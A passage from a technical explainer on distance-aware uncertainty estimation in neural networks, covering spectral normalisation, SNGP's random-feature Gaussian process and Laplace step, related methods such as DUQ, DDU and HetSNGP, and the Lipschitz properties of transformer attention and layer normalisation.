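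The two-sided penalty doesn't guarantee a lower bound. The gradient of a single number points in one direction, and small moves at right angles to it leave that number almost unchanged. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the penalty leaves 3,071 independent directions unconstrained at each image. For example, the map h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ collapses inputs that differ only in x₂, but its gradient has length 1 everywhere, so it would incur no penalty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative and acknowledge that collapse still seems mathematically possible.

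The penalty's effect depended on the task. For DUQ networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers, it raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax network reached an AUROC of 0.906, so DUQ beat it only with the penalty. For networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, and tested against handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.948 without a penalty, 0.955 with λ = 0.05 and 0.932 with a stronger penalty of λ = 0.5. The gain at λ = 0.05 was about as large as the variation between training runs.

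The penalty also slows training, because the gradient has to be differentiated again with respect to the weights. One pass through the training data took 103 seconds with the penalty and 27 seconds without it. A deep ensemble of five softmax networks took 105 seconds, so DUQ was barely faster to train, but it was about four times faster at test time. Spectral normalisation adds only a few multiplications per weight matrix during training and none at test time, when the rescaled weights are ordinary weights.

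Another reason later methods mostly chose spectral normalisation is stability. Liu and colleagues report that the two-sided penalty can make deep residual networks unstable to train, and that it constrained the model too much on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100. Their own method competes with DUQ, but a separate group had similar trouble. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training DUQ with a larger network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet failed to produce a model of reasonable quality. The group blamed the penalty and replaced it with spectral normalisation. Even then, DUQ needed careful tuning and trained less stably than two other single-network methods, so the penalty was probably not the only problem.

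### Where practice leaves the theorem

The theorem requires α to be below 1, but networks trained for uncertainty estimation often don't meet this condition. According to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021), distance-aware methods have typically used spectral normalisation with bounds between 3 and 6. With α = 3, the triangle inequality implies only that the output distance is at least −2 times the input distance, which is true of every function. The branch g(x) = −x satisfies such a bound, but the block x + g(x) then maps every input to 0. The bound also applies to each weight matrix separately, so a branch with two convolutions and a bound of 6 can have a Lipschitz constant of up to 36.

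Developers choose loose bounds because tight ones limit what the network can learn. If α is small, each block can change its input only slightly. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, a bound of 0.9 gave an accuracy of 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.6% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 95.8% and 92.5% for a bound of 3. Without any normalisation, the accuracies were 95.5% and 92.2%. The unnormalised networks also outperformed those with the tighter bound at OOD detection on CIFAR-10, where they had the highest average AUROC.

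The theorem also requires every block's output to have the same dimension as its input, but image classifiers reduce thousands of pixel values to a few hundred features. A linear layer that reduces dimension has a matrix with fewer rows than columns, so it maps some different inputs to the same output. Smith and colleagues prove more generally that no function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one can be bi-Lipschitz.

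One can find inputs that collapse by starting from any image and repeatedly taking a small step of length ε in a direction that leaves the features unchanged to a first approximation. Each step moves the features by an amount proportional to ε². Covering a total distance C takes C/ε steps, which together move the features by an amount proportional to Cε. A small enough ε therefore gives two images that are a distance C apart and have nearly identical features.

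This result concerns the whole input space, and natural images may occupy only a thin part of it. Dropping a coordinate that is 0 in all the training data preserves every distance between training points. But it also makes a strange input indistinguishable from a training point if the two differ only in that coordinate, and the method is supposed to detect such inputs.

In the 2022 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues accept that networks that reduce the dimension cannot strictly preserve distances, and they consider strict preservation probably undesirable. They argue for approximate preservation, in which the developer adjusts c to balance the network's flexibility against its ability to preserve distances. They choose c with validation data, but accuracy on familiar validation data gives little guidance because it does not reveal collapse.

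Another option is to reduce the input's dimension in a way that loses as little as possible. Goldenberg, Schram and colleagues (2023), in *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions*, estimate the condition of capacitors in a particle accelerator's power supply from simulated electrical signals. Their network reduces 7,000 measurements to 64 features before the residual layers. An identity skip connection can't map 7,000 numbers to 64, so a spectrally normalised layer here would have an upper bound on how much it stretches distances but no lower bound. They replace it with a fixed projection computed from the singular value decomposition of the training data. The projection keeps 64 directions that capture most of the data and preserves distances along them exactly.

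The training samples all had lengths above 39, and the projection shortened each by at most about 0.015. Distances between features also matched distances between inputs much more closely than with the normalised layer. However, these signals were unusually easy to compress, and the projection preserves only the kinds of difference found in the training data. A faulty signal that differs from the training data in a direction the projection discards would still look normal.

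### What convolutional networks keep

Convolutional residual networks cannot preserve all distances, so Smith and colleagues ask which distances these networks do preserve. They note that common downsampling layers are equivalent to an operation that keeps every pixel, followed by a step that drops some of them. If that step keeps every second pixel, the rows (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both become (1, 1). Patterns that vary slowly across the image, its *low frequencies*, survive this step, but fine detail can disappear or become indistinguishable from other patterns. Most of the content of natural images is in the low frequencies, so a network that preserved them could still tell many images apart.

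Their main theorem is that a residual block preserves low-frequency distances up to a positive factor if the branch has a Lipschitz constant below 1 and the difference between the two images is strongest at low frequencies wherever it enters a ReLU. A convolution scales each frequency separately, so it cannot turn fine detail into coarse patterns. A ReLU mixes frequencies, but they claim that it cannot increase the low-frequency part of such a difference. The rest follows from the triangle inequality, as before.

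The claim about the ReLU is not true in general. A counterexample uses two four-pixel images, x = (2.8, 1, −0.8, 1) and y = (0, 0, 0, 0), and a filter that keeps only the average, which is the lowest frequency. The difference between the images has an average of 1 and a strength of at most 0.9 at every other frequency, so it meets the condition. The ReLU replaces −0.8 with 0, which raises the average from 1 to 1.2. If the branch applies the ReLU and then multiplies by −1/1.2, its Lipschitz constant is 0.83, but adding its output to x gives about (0.47, 0.17, −0.8, 0.17), whose average is 0. The block leaves y at 0, so the low-frequency distance between the two images is now 0. The theorem therefore needs a stronger condition, and the evidence for approximate preservation comes mainly from measurements.

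Smith and colleagues measured how often the branches of trained networks reduced the low-frequency distance between images, as the triangle inequality argument requires. They found no violations when the bounds were below 1. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper gives two formulas for the check, and one filters the images before applying the branch. Any branch with a Lipschitz constant below 1 automatically passes that version.

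With looser bounds of 3, 6 or 9, and with no normalisation at all, every layer passed on CIFAR-10 for all the images tested. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the first block passed for only 55% to 69% of the images under these settings, although later blocks nearly always passed. Most networks that initially violated the condition came to satisfy it during training, and Smith and colleagues cannot explain why. The CIFAR-10 result supports the idea that residual networks tend to keep coarse differences between natural images, but it doesn't show that spectral normalisation is responsible, since the layers also passed without it.

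Collapsed inputs are also easy to find on purpose. Smith and colleagues wrote a search that changes an image step by step while holding its features nearly constant. On CIFAR-10, it moved images by 4.47 while their features moved by only 0.89 with a bound of 0.9 and 0.71 with a bound of 6, so the tighter bound helped somewhat. When they restricted the search to low-frequency changes, the features moved even less, by 0.63 and 0.50 respectively, although the theory predicts that these changes are the hardest to make without moving the features. The prediction held only after they added filters that removed fine detail after every residual block, and these filters greatly reduced the network's accuracy.

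## How is distance in feature space turned into a probability?

Even if the hidden layers preserved every distance, the output layer would still have to turn the distance between an input's features and the training features into a probability. SNGP does this with an approximate Gaussian process (GP), which gives each logit a mean and a variance. The mean works like an ordinary logit, and the variance lowers the confidence.

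### Random features in place of an exact GP

An exact GP compares each new input with all N training examples and has to invert an N × N matrix, at a cost that grows with N³. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the matrix would have 2.5 billion entries and the inversion would take about 10¹⁴ operations. Liu and colleagues avoid this by passing the feature vector h through a layer of D random cosines, usually with D = 1,024:

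φ(h) = √(2σ²/D) · cos(Wh/ℓ + b)

The entries of W come from a standard normal distribution and those of b from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π. W and b stay fixed during training. The developer chooses the amplitude σ and the length scale ℓ.

These features approximate the radial basis function kernel because 2 cos A · cos B = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B). The dot product φ(h)·φ(h′) is σ² times an average of D such terms. The cos(A + B) part averages to about zero because b is random. The cos(A − B) part depends only on the difference h − h′, and its average over the random W is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2ℓ²), which is the kernel. With 1,024 features, the typical error is at most about 3% of σ².

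A linear layer then computes the mean logit of class k as φ(h)·β_k. The weights β_k are the only trained part of the output layer. Ordinary gradient descent trains them together with the hidden layers, minimising the NLL plus a penalty on the size of β. Since a cosine stays between −1 and 1, the logits are bounded, unlike those of the ReLU networks in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

### The Laplace step

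Many different weights β would fit the training data about equally well. If they disagree about a new input, the logit there is uncertain. The *Laplace approximation* describes the plausible weights by a normal distribution around the trained ones. Its *precision matrix*, the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. For two classes, this is

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

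where the sum runs over the training examples and pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i. (In the main text, Liu and colleagues multiply I by a constant τ, which they use inconsistently. Their appendix sets it to 1.) The variance of the logit at a new input x is then

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

The variance is low if φ(x) points in a direction that many training examples share, and high if few do. The developer sums the precision matrix over the last pass through the training data and inverts it once at the end. In theory, the hidden layers should stop learning during that pass, because changes to them alter the features, but Liu and colleagues found that letting them keep learning made no significant difference.

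| Step | How often | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Random features from d hidden features | every input | D × d |
| Mean logits for K classes | every input | D × K |
| Addition to the precision matrix | once per training example | D² |
| Inversion | once | D³ |
| Variance | every prediction | D² |

None of these steps needs a matrix that grows with the number of training examples. With D = 1,024, D² is about a million.

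Because of the factor p(1 − p), the variance depends on the predicted probability as well as on distance. Suppose n training examples have exactly the same features as the new input, and no others are close. The variance is then σ²/(1 + n·p(1 − p)·σ²). With σ² = 1 and n = 100, it is 0.04 if the network gives these examples a probability of 0.5, 0.50 at a probability of 0.99, and 0.91 at 0.999, compared with 1 if there were no training examples nearby. Training pushes probabilities towards 1, so it weakens the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A larger amplitude restores some of that contrast. With σ² = 400 and a probability of 0.999, the variance is about 10 at the training examples and 400 far away from them.

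With more than two classes, each class k should have its own precision matrix, with weights p_k(1 − p_k). For the 1,000 classes of the image dataset ImageNet, these matrices would hold about a billion numbers. On tasks with many classes, Liu and colleagues therefore use one matrix for all classes, with weights p*(1 − p*), where p* is the probability of the most likely class. The resulting covariance is a lower bound on the covariances of the separate classes, although they describe it as an upper bound. If a ten-class model gives its top class 0.95 and splits the rest evenly, the weight is 0.0475 for the top class and about 0.0055 for each of the others. Larger weights give higher precision and therefore smaller variance, so the shared matrix understates the uncertainty about the less likely classes.

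### From variance to confidence

In a two-class model, the logit z now has a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The predicted probability is the average of the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), over this distribution. The average has no closed form. One can estimate it by drawing random logits, which is cheap because only the last step has to be repeated, or use the *mean-field* approximation:

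p ≈ sigmoid( m / √(1 + λv) ), with λ = π/8 ≈ 0.39

A mean logit of 4 gives a confidence of 0.982 if the variance is 0. If the variance is 10, the denominator is √4.93 = 2.22, the logit shrinks to 1.80, and the confidence falls to 0.858. Numerical integration gives 0.865, so the approximation is close. Confidence falls because the sigmoid is almost flat at 4, so raising the logit to 7 adds much less confidence than lowering it to 1 removes. With more classes, SNGP divides all the logits by the same denominator before the softmax. If the top logit of ten is 4 and the others are 0, a variance of 10 lowers the confidence from 0.86 to 0.40 without changing the predicted class.

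The denominator works like the temperature T in temperature scaling. If every input had the same variance, the two methods would be identical. SNGP gives each input its own temperature, which rises as the features move away from the training data. The temperature is never below 1, so the variance can reduce overconfidence but cannot correct underconfidence.

### Why the variance levels off

Far from the training data, the kernel values are close to 0, so the variance of an exact GP returns to its value before training, here σ². With random features, the variance is also at most about σ². The squared length of φ(x) is about σ² for every input, because cos² averages ½, and training examples can only add to the precision, which cannot raise the variance.

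The length scale ℓ sets how soon the variance reaches this ceiling. With ℓ = 2, the default in SNGP, the kernel is 0.61 at a feature distance of 2 and 0.01 at a distance of 6. An input at a distance of 600 gets practically the same variance as one at a distance of 6. Liu and colleagues found that ℓ matters little, probably because the hidden layers can adjust the scale of the features during training. They also found little effect from an optional layer normalisation between the hidden layers and the GP layer. This second result is odd for a method based on preserving distances, since layer normalisation discards the length of the feature vector.

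The amplitude and λ set how far confidence can fall. For λ = π/8 and a mean logit of 4, the formula gives:

| Variance far from the data (σ²) | Temperature | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.967 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.858 |
| 100 | 6.35 | 0.653 |
| 400 | 12.6 | 0.579 |

Finite variance alone cannot bring the confidence down to 0.5. In an exact GP, the mean logit returns to 0 far from the data, so the confidence there is 0.5 whatever the variance is. The variance matters most at intermediate distances, where the mean logit is still large. With random features, the mean does not quite return to 0, because cosines repeat instead of fading out. If the layer learns a logit of 4 at a single cluster of training data, using the smallest weights that can produce it, the logit far away typically still varies by about 4/√1,024 = 0.125 on either side of 0. This variation appears as small periodic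 ripples in a one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues.

### Tuning the amplitude

Liu and colleagues choose the amplitude by minimising NLL on held-out familiar data, and compare its role to that of a temperature. They chose 20 for CIFAR-10, 1 for ImageNet, 0.1 for messages to a chatbot and 0.001 for bacterial DNA sequences. If these are values of σ in the formulas above, the variance can reach about 400 on CIFAR-10 but only about a millionth on the DNA task. In that case, the mean-field denominator is practically 1 for every DNA sequence, so any improvement in calibration there must have come from changes to the mean logits.

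Tuning on familiar data also doesn't determine the confidence on unfamiliar inputs, because it sets only the overall level of the variance. The features and the precision matrix determine how much higher the variance is far from the data. Suppose two models both need a temperature of 1.5 on familiar inputs, which corresponds to a variance of 3.2. If the variance far from the data is twice as high in the first model, an unfamiliar input with a mean logit of 4 gets a confidence of 0.89. If it is ten times as high in the second, the same logit gets a confidence of 0.75. Both models have the same calibration on the held-out familiar data, so we can't use those data to tell which confidence is more appropriate.

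The amplitude σ² can change which inputs are flagged as OOD. According to Liu and colleagues, it usually has little effect on OOD detection, probably because multiplying every variance by a constant does not change their order. That explanation is incomplete because the variance near the data does not grow in proportion to σ², and confidence also depends on the mean logit. Suppose a familiar but ambiguous input has a mean logit of 1 and shares its features with 100 training examples. Its variance is about 0.05 and its confidence is 0.73 whether σ² is 1 or 100. An unfamiliar input with a mean logit of 4 and a variance of σ² has a confidence of 0.967 when σ² is 1 and 0.653 when σ² is 100. Ranking by confidence therefore flags the familiar input when σ² is 1 and the unfamiliar one when σ² is 100.

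An SNGP model can also rank inputs by a score other than its confidence. Liu and colleagues tried the *Dempster–Shafer* score, K/(K + Σ_k exp(z_k)), where z_k is the logit of class k. The softmax gives ten logits of 0 and ten logits of 5 the same uniform probabilities, but this score is 0.5 for the first set and 0.007 for the second. The score is not the probability of any event, but it separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers better than the model's confidence did (AUROC 0.984 versus 0.960).

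### Centroids, inducing points and densities

DUQ scores an input by its distance from each class's central point, or *centroid*. A learned matrix W_c maps the features h to an n-dimensional vector for class c, and the centroid e_c is a moving average of these vectors over the training examples of that class. The score is

K_c = exp( −‖W_c h − e_c‖² / (2nℓ²) )

Training treats each class's score as a separate yes-or-no prediction of whether the input belongs to that class. The scores therefore don't have to add up to 1, and far from every centroid they all approach 0. Dividing them by their sum would give probabilities but discard the information about distance. For example, if one class in a ten-class model scores 0.011 and the other nine score 0.0001 each, the top class would get a probability of 0.92 even though the input is far from every centroid.

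*Deterministic uncertainty estimation* (DUE), a later method from van Amersfoort and colleagues, also uses a GP but approximates it differently from SNGP. It summarises the training set with a small number m of *inducing points*, which are learned locations in feature space, and learns a normal distribution for the function's values at these points. DUE computes the mean and variance at a new input from its kernel values with the inducing points, so the largest matrix to invert is m × m. It then draws random logits and averages their softmax outputs, which gives proper probabilities. Its uncertainty reflects distance from the inducing points, so it depends on how well they cover the training data. In a one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues, the mean of a GP of this kind did not return to 0 away from the data, though they add that a more modern version might fix this.

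Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) leaves the softmax layer as it is. After training, it fits one normal distribution to the features of each class, with its own mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, and computes the density of a new input's features:

q(h) = Σ_c π_c · N(h; μ_c, Σ_c)

Here π_c is the share of training examples in class c. A low density indicates an unfamiliar input, and the entropy of the softmax output measures the noise in the task. The density is not a probability, and its value depends on the scale of the features. In a network with 640 features, doubling every feature divides the density by 2⁶⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹³, but doesn't change how inputs rank by density. An input with a very low density can still have a softmax confidence of 0.99, so the developer has to choose a density below which to reject the prediction.

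*Mahalanobis* scoring also leaves the classifier unchanged. It computes the mean of the features in each class, but uses one covariance matrix Σ for all of them. The score is the squared distance to the closest class mean, measured relative to the spread of the training features:

M(h) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Moving one unit away from the mean adds 1 to the score along the first feature and 100 along the second. If the features were normally distributed, one could calculate how often a familiar input lies that far from the mean. That frequency would still not be the probability that the input is familiar, or that the predicted label is correct.

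| Method | Measures closeness to | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP | all training features, through random features | class probabilities |
| DUE | learned inducing points | class probabilities |
| DUQ | the centroid of each class | one score per class, not adding up to 1 |
| DDU | a normal distribution for each class | a density for ranking, and unchanged softmax probabilities |
| Mahalanobis | the mean of each class | a distance for ranking |

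A method can return probabilities without being calibrated. In SNGP and DUE, distance affects the stated confidence, so calibration depends partly on how the method converts distance into confidence. In DDU and Mahalanobis scoring, calibration depends entirely on the softmax layer, and the developer can apply temperature scaling without changing the distance score.

### Adding label noise

SNGP's variance shrinks as training data accumulate, but some labels remain uncertain however many examples there are. ImageNet, for instance, contains about 100 breeds of dog that human labellers often confuse. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, add this second kind of uncertainty to SNGP. Their method, HetSNGP, starts with the vector f of GP logits and adds random noise that depends on the input:

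u = f + d(x) ⊙ ε + V(x) ε′

Here ε and ε′ are vectors of standard normal random numbers, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A small network computes the vector d(x) and the matrix V(x) from the features. d(x) scales the independent noise of each class, and V(x) adds noise that is correlated between classes. V(x) has one row per class but only a few columns, because a full covariance matrix for the 21,843 classes of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the dataset, would have 477 million entries for every image.

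To make a prediction, HetSNGP draws β, ε and ε′ many times, applies a softmax with an adjustable temperature to each resulting u, and averages the outputs. The variance of u is the sum of the GP variance and the noise variance. A familiar photograph of an ambiguous dog might have a GP variance of 0.1 and a noise variance of 3, while an unfamiliar image might have 10 and 0.5. The 0.5 is unreliable because the noise network was not trained on images like the unfamiliar one. But the total variance is still at least 10, because the noise variance cannot be negative.

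The order of the two steps matters because, when Fortuin and colleagues combined the variances in other ways, the two parts competed and the noise network tended to account for as much of the uncertainty as possible. Even the working version did not improve calibration over plain SNGP. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 76.9% and NLL improved from 0.947 to 0.927, but ECE worsened from 0.014 to 0.033, the same as an ordinary network's.

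### Replacing the softmax

SNGP and HetSNGP both have to approximate the average of a softmax over normally distributed logits. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, propose changing the output function so that most of the calculation has a closed form. They replace the exponential function in the softmax with either the sigmoid or Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For Φ and a logit with mean μ and variance v, the average is exactly Φ(μ/√(1 + v)). The predicted probability of class c is then

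p_c ≈ Φ(μ_c/√(1 + v_c)) / Σ_k Φ(μ_k/√(1 + v_k))

For three classes with mean logits of 2, −2 and −2, the confidence is 0.96 if the variances are 0 and 0.57 if they are 10. As the variances grow, every Φ approaches ½ and each class's predicted probability approaches 1/3. The same shortcut does not work for a softmax in which all classes share one variance, as in SNGP. The average exponential of a logit with mean μ and variance v is exp(μ + v/2), and the common factor exp(v/2) cancels in the division by the sum, so the confidence would be the same at every distance from the data.

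The formula is an approximation because it divides one average by another, whereas the true prediction is the average of the ratio. The two agree if the sum over the classes does not vary. The average for each class is exact except with the sigmoid, which requires the same approximation that SNGP uses for two classes.

On ImageNet, a network with a last-layer Laplace approximation and a sigmoid output had an ECE of 0.010 with the closed form and 0.015 with an average over 1,000 random draws. The random draws estimate the true average more accurately, so the closed form's approximation error happened to improve calibration. With Φ in place of the sigmoid, the two ECEs were practically equal.

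Mucsányi and colleagues also found lower ECE than with a softmax on ImageNet for all three kinds of model they tested, including SNGP. However, they also changed the training loss to one that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and that loss improved the networks even without any variance. The closed form saves only a little compute for large models, because drawing 1,000 sets of logits adds about 7% to one pass through ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The closed form also uses only each logit's own variance, so it ignores the correlations between classes that HetSNGP adds through V(x).

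## Can a transformer be Lipschitz, and does it then preserve distances?

By the residual-block theorem, a stack of transformer blocks is distance-preserving if every branch has a Lipschitz constant below 1. But attention in an ordinary transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have since designed attention layers with one, mostly to stabilise training or to protect against small malicious changes to the input. Both purposes require only an upper bound on how much the network stretches distances, while uncertainty estimation also requires a lower bound.

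### Why dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that the rate at which attention's output changes contains a variance of the tokens, which can be arbitrarily large. In the simplest case, each token is a single number and the query, key and value weights are all 1. The output for token i is then a weighted average of the N tokens:

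f_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j, with P_ij proportional to exp(x_i x_j)

If x₁ = 0, all its scores are 0 and it gives every token the same weight, 1/N. The derivative at that point is

∂f₁/∂x₁ = 1/N + Var(x₁, …, x_N)

The first term arises because token 1 is part of the average. The variance term arises because moving x₁ away from 0 shifts weight towards the tokens with the same sign as x₁, and this changes the average more if the tokens are further apart. For the tokens 0, t and −t, the derivative is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. With t = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.76.

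Spectral normalisation cannot fix this, because limiting the query and key weights only multiplies the variance by a smaller constant, and t can still grow without limit. The lower bound also fails. With a value weight of −0.5, a block with a skip connection computes x_i − 0.5 f_i. The inputs (0, 10, −10) and (5, 10, −10) are 5 apart, but the block maps both to (0, 5, −5), to at least nine decimal places. In the first input, the token 0 averages all three tokens and stays at 0. In the second, the token 5 puts nearly all its weight on the token 10 and moves to 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. No weight exceeds 1 in size, so spectral normalisation with a bound of 1 would leave them all unchanged.

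### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a squared distance. In their *L2 attention*, the weight that token i gives to token j is

P_ij proportional to exp( −‖q_i − k_j‖² / √d )

where d is the dimension of the queries and keys. In the example with tokens 0, t and −t, the derivative is now 1.42 for t = 1 and 1.00 for t = 10, and it never exceeds about 1.65. Distant tokens get so little weight that their distance no longer matters.

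This works only if queries and keys use the same weight matrix. A token's query and key are then identical, so its distance to itself is zero and far-away tokens receive little attention weight. With different matrices, two tokens that are far apart can both match a query better than the token's own key does, and the variance is again unbounded. The proof also requires an extra multiplication by a matrix built from the query weights, which Kim and colleagues consider harmless in practice.

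For ordinary Euclidean distance, their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is the product of the weight norms and a factor that depends on the number of tokens N:

√N · (4φ⁻¹(N − 1) + 1) / √d, with φ(x) = x·exp(x + 1)

The inverse function φ⁻¹ grows a little more slowly than log N. Without the division by √d, the factor is 115 for 100 tokens and about 2,640 for 10,000 tokens. If distance is instead measured as the largest change in any single coordinate, the bound grows only like log N.

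To satisfy the residual-block theorem, Kim and colleagues divide the attention output by the second, tighter bound. They needed this for invertibility, the ability to recover a block's input from its output, so theirs is one of the few designs whose purpose also requires a lower bound. They tested it on predicting the next character of English text:

| Attention | Test NLL, 2 layers | Test NLL, 8 layers | Best test NLL |
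|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.017 | 1.017 (8 layers) |
| L2, shared query and key weights | 1.168 | 1.024 | 1.008 (12 layers) |
| L2, divided by its bound | 1.246 | 1.079 | 1.029 (16 layers) |

The constrained model needed twice as many layers to come close to the ordinary one. It trained stably at up to 18 layers with a fixed learning rate, while the dot-product model failed to train beyond 10. These models were small by present standards, and the constraint covered only the attention branches, so the experiment does not show how making a whole transformer distance-preserving would affect its performance or the number of layers it needs.

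Kim and colleagues also tried to recover inputs from outputs. Given y = x + f(x), they repeatedly replaced their estimate of x with y − f(x), which converges to the right answer if f has a Lipschitz constant below 1. This worked for L2 attention when they scaled f down enough, but failed for dot-product attention. They conclude that the dot-product block is not invertible, but the procedure can also fail on invertible blocks. For example, if f(x) = 2x, the block computes 3x, which is easy to invert, but the procedure diverges. The collapsing pair of inputs above is stronger evidence that the dot-product block is not invertible.

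### Bounded inputs and long sequences

Dot-product attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs cannot be arbitrarily large, and in a transformer they usually can't be. Layer normalisation gives every vector of d numbers a length of about √d before the learned scale and shift. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for n tokens of length at most R, the constant is at most

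√3 ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n )

where ‖V‖ is the spectral norm of the value matrix and A combines the query and key matrices. For fixed R, this grows like √n. Part of the reason is that many tokens can attend to the same one. If all n tokens put nearly all their weight on one token, moving that token by ε moves all n outputs by about ε, for a total distance of √n · ε.

Attention can reach the worst-case √n growth at realistic lengths. Castin and colleagues measured the local constant in BERT, which is the most that small changes around a given input can be stretched. It grew at about n^(1/4) on text from *Alice in Wonderland* and like √n on inputs they built to be difficult. In pretrained GPT-2, it sometimes grew even faster than √n, apparently because longer texts also produced larger vectors after normalisation.

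Castin and colleagues also give a bound that does not depend on n, but it grows exponentially with R². The bound is about 10⁸⁶ for vectors of 768 numbers, a common size, and query, key and value matrices with spectral norms of 1 in a 64-dimensional attention head. Dividing the output by this bound would make it almost zero. The difficulty is smaller for image transformers, which usually process a fixed number of patches.

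These bounds use the size of the inputs and weights but ignore where the attention goes. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, include the attention weights themselves. If a token distributes its attention according to the probabilities p, with p₁ the largest and p₂ the second largest, the softmax stretches small changes in the scores by at most

p₁ (1 − p₁ + p₂)

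This is never more than ½. It is ½ if the token splits its attention equally between two others, 0.02 if it gives one of them 99%, and 0.005 if it spreads its attention evenly over 196 image patches. Attention is therefore least sensitive when it is either very concentrated or very even. For the three tokens 0, 10 and −10, the available bounds compare as follows:

| Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Value |
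|---|---|
| Castin and colleagues, for any three tokens up to size 10 | 625 |
| Yudin and colleagues, for any three tokens up to size 10 | 348 |
| Yudin and colleagues, using the attention weights at these tokens | 134 |
| True local constant at these tokens | 67 |

Yudin and colleagues found that the local bound was also much tighter than earlier ones in a large image transformer. But it applies only near the input where it is evaluated. Distance awareness concerns inputs that may be far from all the training data, so local bounds at the training images would not show that a model is distance-aware.

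### What layer normalisation does to distances

Layer normalisation discards the length of a vector, as an earlier example showed. It also discards any constant added to every coordinate, because it subtracts the mean. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (101, 102, 103) are 173 apart, but both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). RMSNorm, a simpler version common in recent language models, divides by the length without subtracting the mean. It keeps these two vectors apart but still discards length.

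The effect of this depends on where the normalisation is. BERT and the original transformer compute LN(x + f(x)), so each residual step ends in layer normalisation. The step's lower Lipschitz constant is then zero, however small the Lipschitz constant of f is. If f satisfies the residual-block theorem, x + f(x) can take any value, so two different inputs can give values that differ only by the same constant in every coordinate. The final normalisation maps both to the same output.

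This conclusion covers all possible inputs, but the inputs to later blocks have already been normalised. Before the learned scale and shift, they all have a mean of 0 and the same length, so two of them cannot differ only by a constant or a positive factor. If f makes only small and slowly varying changes, the next normalisation can keep them apart. The loss is more serious at the first normalisation, because the vectors that enter it may differ only by a constant or a positive factor, and it removes both.

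Most newer transformers compute x + f(LN(x)) instead. The branch f(LN(x)) still has the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (101, 102, 103), but adding that output to both inputs leaves them about 173 apart. The residual-block theorem can apply here if the whole branch, including the normalisation, has a Lipschitz constant below 1.

This requirement is hard to meet because layer normalisation magnifies differences between vectors whose entries are nearly equal. For example, it maps (0, 0.001, −0.001) and (0, −0.001, 0.001), which are 0.003 apart, to vectors 3.46 apart, a factor of more than 1,200. Implementations usually add a small number to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If that number is 10⁻⁵, the factor is at most 316.

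The attention that follows also has a large Lipschitz bound. For 196 patches, vectors of length √768, and a 64-dimensional head whose matrices have spectral norms of 1, Yudin and colleagues' bound for inputs of limited size is about 2,700. To guarantee α = 0.5, a developer would have to divide the head's output by about 5,400, before accounting for the normalisation. A trained head may stretch distances far less than the bound allows, but a developer who relies on that instead of scaling the output no longer has the theorem's guarantee. The feed-forward branch would also need a Lipschitz constant below 1.

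Transformers have an advantage over convolutional networks here because their blocks all keep the same dimension, so they don't lose information through repeated downsampling. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and so do 196 tokens with 768 numbers each. Transformers lose information at the end, when the classifier reads only one token's vector or an average over the tokens. Averaging maps the one-dimensional tokens (1, 3) and (2, 2) to the same value. Reading a single token keeps information about the others only if attention has copied it there. Most newer transformers also apply a last layer normalisation before the classifier, which discards a vector's length and any constant added to all its entries. So even if every block preserved distances, the features that reach the output layer would not preserve all distances between inputs.

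### How researchers build Lipschitz transformers

LipsFormer, an image transformer that Qi, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to make the whole architecture Lipschitz. It uses *cosine attention*, which divides queries and keys by their lengths so that large vectors cannot produce large scores. Bounded scores alone don't guarantee that attention is Lipschitz, because the values it averages can still be arbitrarily far apart. LipsFormer also replaces layer normalisation with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This helps with the upper bound by removing a division that magnifies small differences. CenterNorm can still cause collapse, because two inputs that differ only by a constant added to every coordinate get the same output.

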